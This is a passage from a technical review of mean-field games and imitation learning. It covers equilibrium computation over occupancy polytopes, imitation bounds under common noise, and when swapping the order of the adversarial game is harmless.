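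The algorithm repeatedly finds the best trajectory for a single drone, given the swarm's current distribution, and shifts part of the swarm onto it. Splitting the swarm averages the occupancy measures because one drone's movement does not change another's dynamics. The algorithm solves a three-dimensional problem with ten obstacles in minutes on an ordinary workstation.

Aydın and colleagues use the polytope to compute Nash equilibria when the reward is known. With fixed dynamics, $\mu^*$ is the occupancy measure of an equilibrium exactly when

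$$\sum_{n,s,a} r(s,a,\rho^*_n)\, \big(\mu_n(s,a) - \mu^*_n(s,a)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ in the polytope,}$$

where $\rho^*$ is the state distribution of $\mu^*$. Plain gradient steps may fail to converge here, as in the game with payoff $xy$. Their method therefore pulls each step back towards the starting point, by an amount that shrinks over time, and then projects the result onto the polytope. The latest iterate converges to an equilibrium even if there are several, and the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. They name the assumption of fixed dynamics as the main limitation of their analysis.

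### Shocks that hit everyone

Populations also respond to shared events, such as news that moves a financial market. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends Ramponi and colleagues' analysis to this case. These events make the population's path random, so agents need policies that respond to its current distribution. A new constant, $L_E$, limits how strongly policies react to changes in that distribution.

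Their bounds differ sharply between one learner and many. A single learner that joins the expert's population loses at most $H^2 r_{\max}$ times the error in its action probabilities. This holds even if the transitions respond abruptly to the population. If everyone adopts the learner's policy, the corresponding bound on exploitability contains the factor $(1 + L_P + L_E)^H$. It is exponential even with fixed dynamics, because the agents react to a population that consists of agents like themselves. A bound based on the distance between the two populations' occupancy measures is again quadratic in $H$:

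$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) \le \varepsilon \Big( H\big(2L_r + 3L_E r_{\max} + r_{\max}\big) + 3H^2 r_{\max}(L_E + L_P) \Big).$$

Setting $L_E = 0$ gives Ramponi and colleagues' result. As before, the bounds take the error as given and do not involve the swap.

Lambrecht and Laurière tested imitation in three simulated environments: a choice between two congested options, a beach with a popular bar, and a street with two night clubs. In every setting they tried, policies that took the population's distribution as input imitated the expert better than policies that did not. In the night club environment, the advantage was less clear when measured by the reward of a single learner among experts.

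Their two-option model shows how a shock can make the occupancy set non-convex. With probability $1-\eta$ an agent ends up in the state it chose. Otherwise, it ends up in state 1 with probability

$$\frac{e\,\rho(1)}{e\,\rho(1) + (1-e)\,\rho(0)},$$

where $e$ is the shock, a number between 0 and 1. For $e = 1/2$ this is just $\rho(1)$, and with $\eta = 1/2$ the model becomes the earlier example where agents follow their own choice half the time and copy the population otherwise. The set is then a polytope.

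For $e = 3/4$, the probability is 0 when $\rho(1) = 0$ and 1 when $\rho(1) = 1$, but $3/4$ when $\rho(1) = 1/2$, so the next distribution is not an affine function of the current one. Averaging the paths of two populations that experienced the same shocks generally gives a path that no policy can produce.

### When the heuristic swap is harmless

If the data come from a single expert population and the learner can use that expert's policy, both values are again 0, whatever the shape of the occupancy set. This covers the setting Ramponi and colleagues had in mind, so their heuristic swap does not change the value of the game. With a finite sample, the gap is at most the estimation error, as in the single-agent case.

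Equal values still do not guarantee a good policy, because a reward of zero everywhere remains an optimal first move for the adversary. An entropy bonus helps here even without convexity. Suppose the expert gives every action positive probability, and the adversary chooses the reward $\log \pi_{E,n}(a \mid s)$ at step $n$. If everyone follows $\pi$, their total reward plus entropy is

$$-\sum_{n} \sum_s \rho^{\pi}_n(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_n(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{E,n}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

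This is never positive, and it is zero only if $\pi$ agrees with the expert in every state the population visits. A population of experts is therefore the only best reply, no matter how the transitions depend on the population.

If the adversary's rewards have no bound or penalty, this reward is also an optimal first move, and the two orders of play have equal values. But there may be other optimal rewards with additional best replies, which a convex occupancy set would rule out. If training settles on one of those rewards, a mean-field control algorithm could still return the wrong population.

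The swap is riskier when the learner lacks some of the expert's abilities, or when the data mix several populations, as in the attractor example. Traffic records from different days could mix populations if shocks changed how drivers behaved. Lambrecht and Laurière avoid this mixing by comparing the learner's and the expert's populations under the same shocks before averaging the distances. If the records show which population each trajectory came from, the learner can also imitate one population at a time, each of which it can match.
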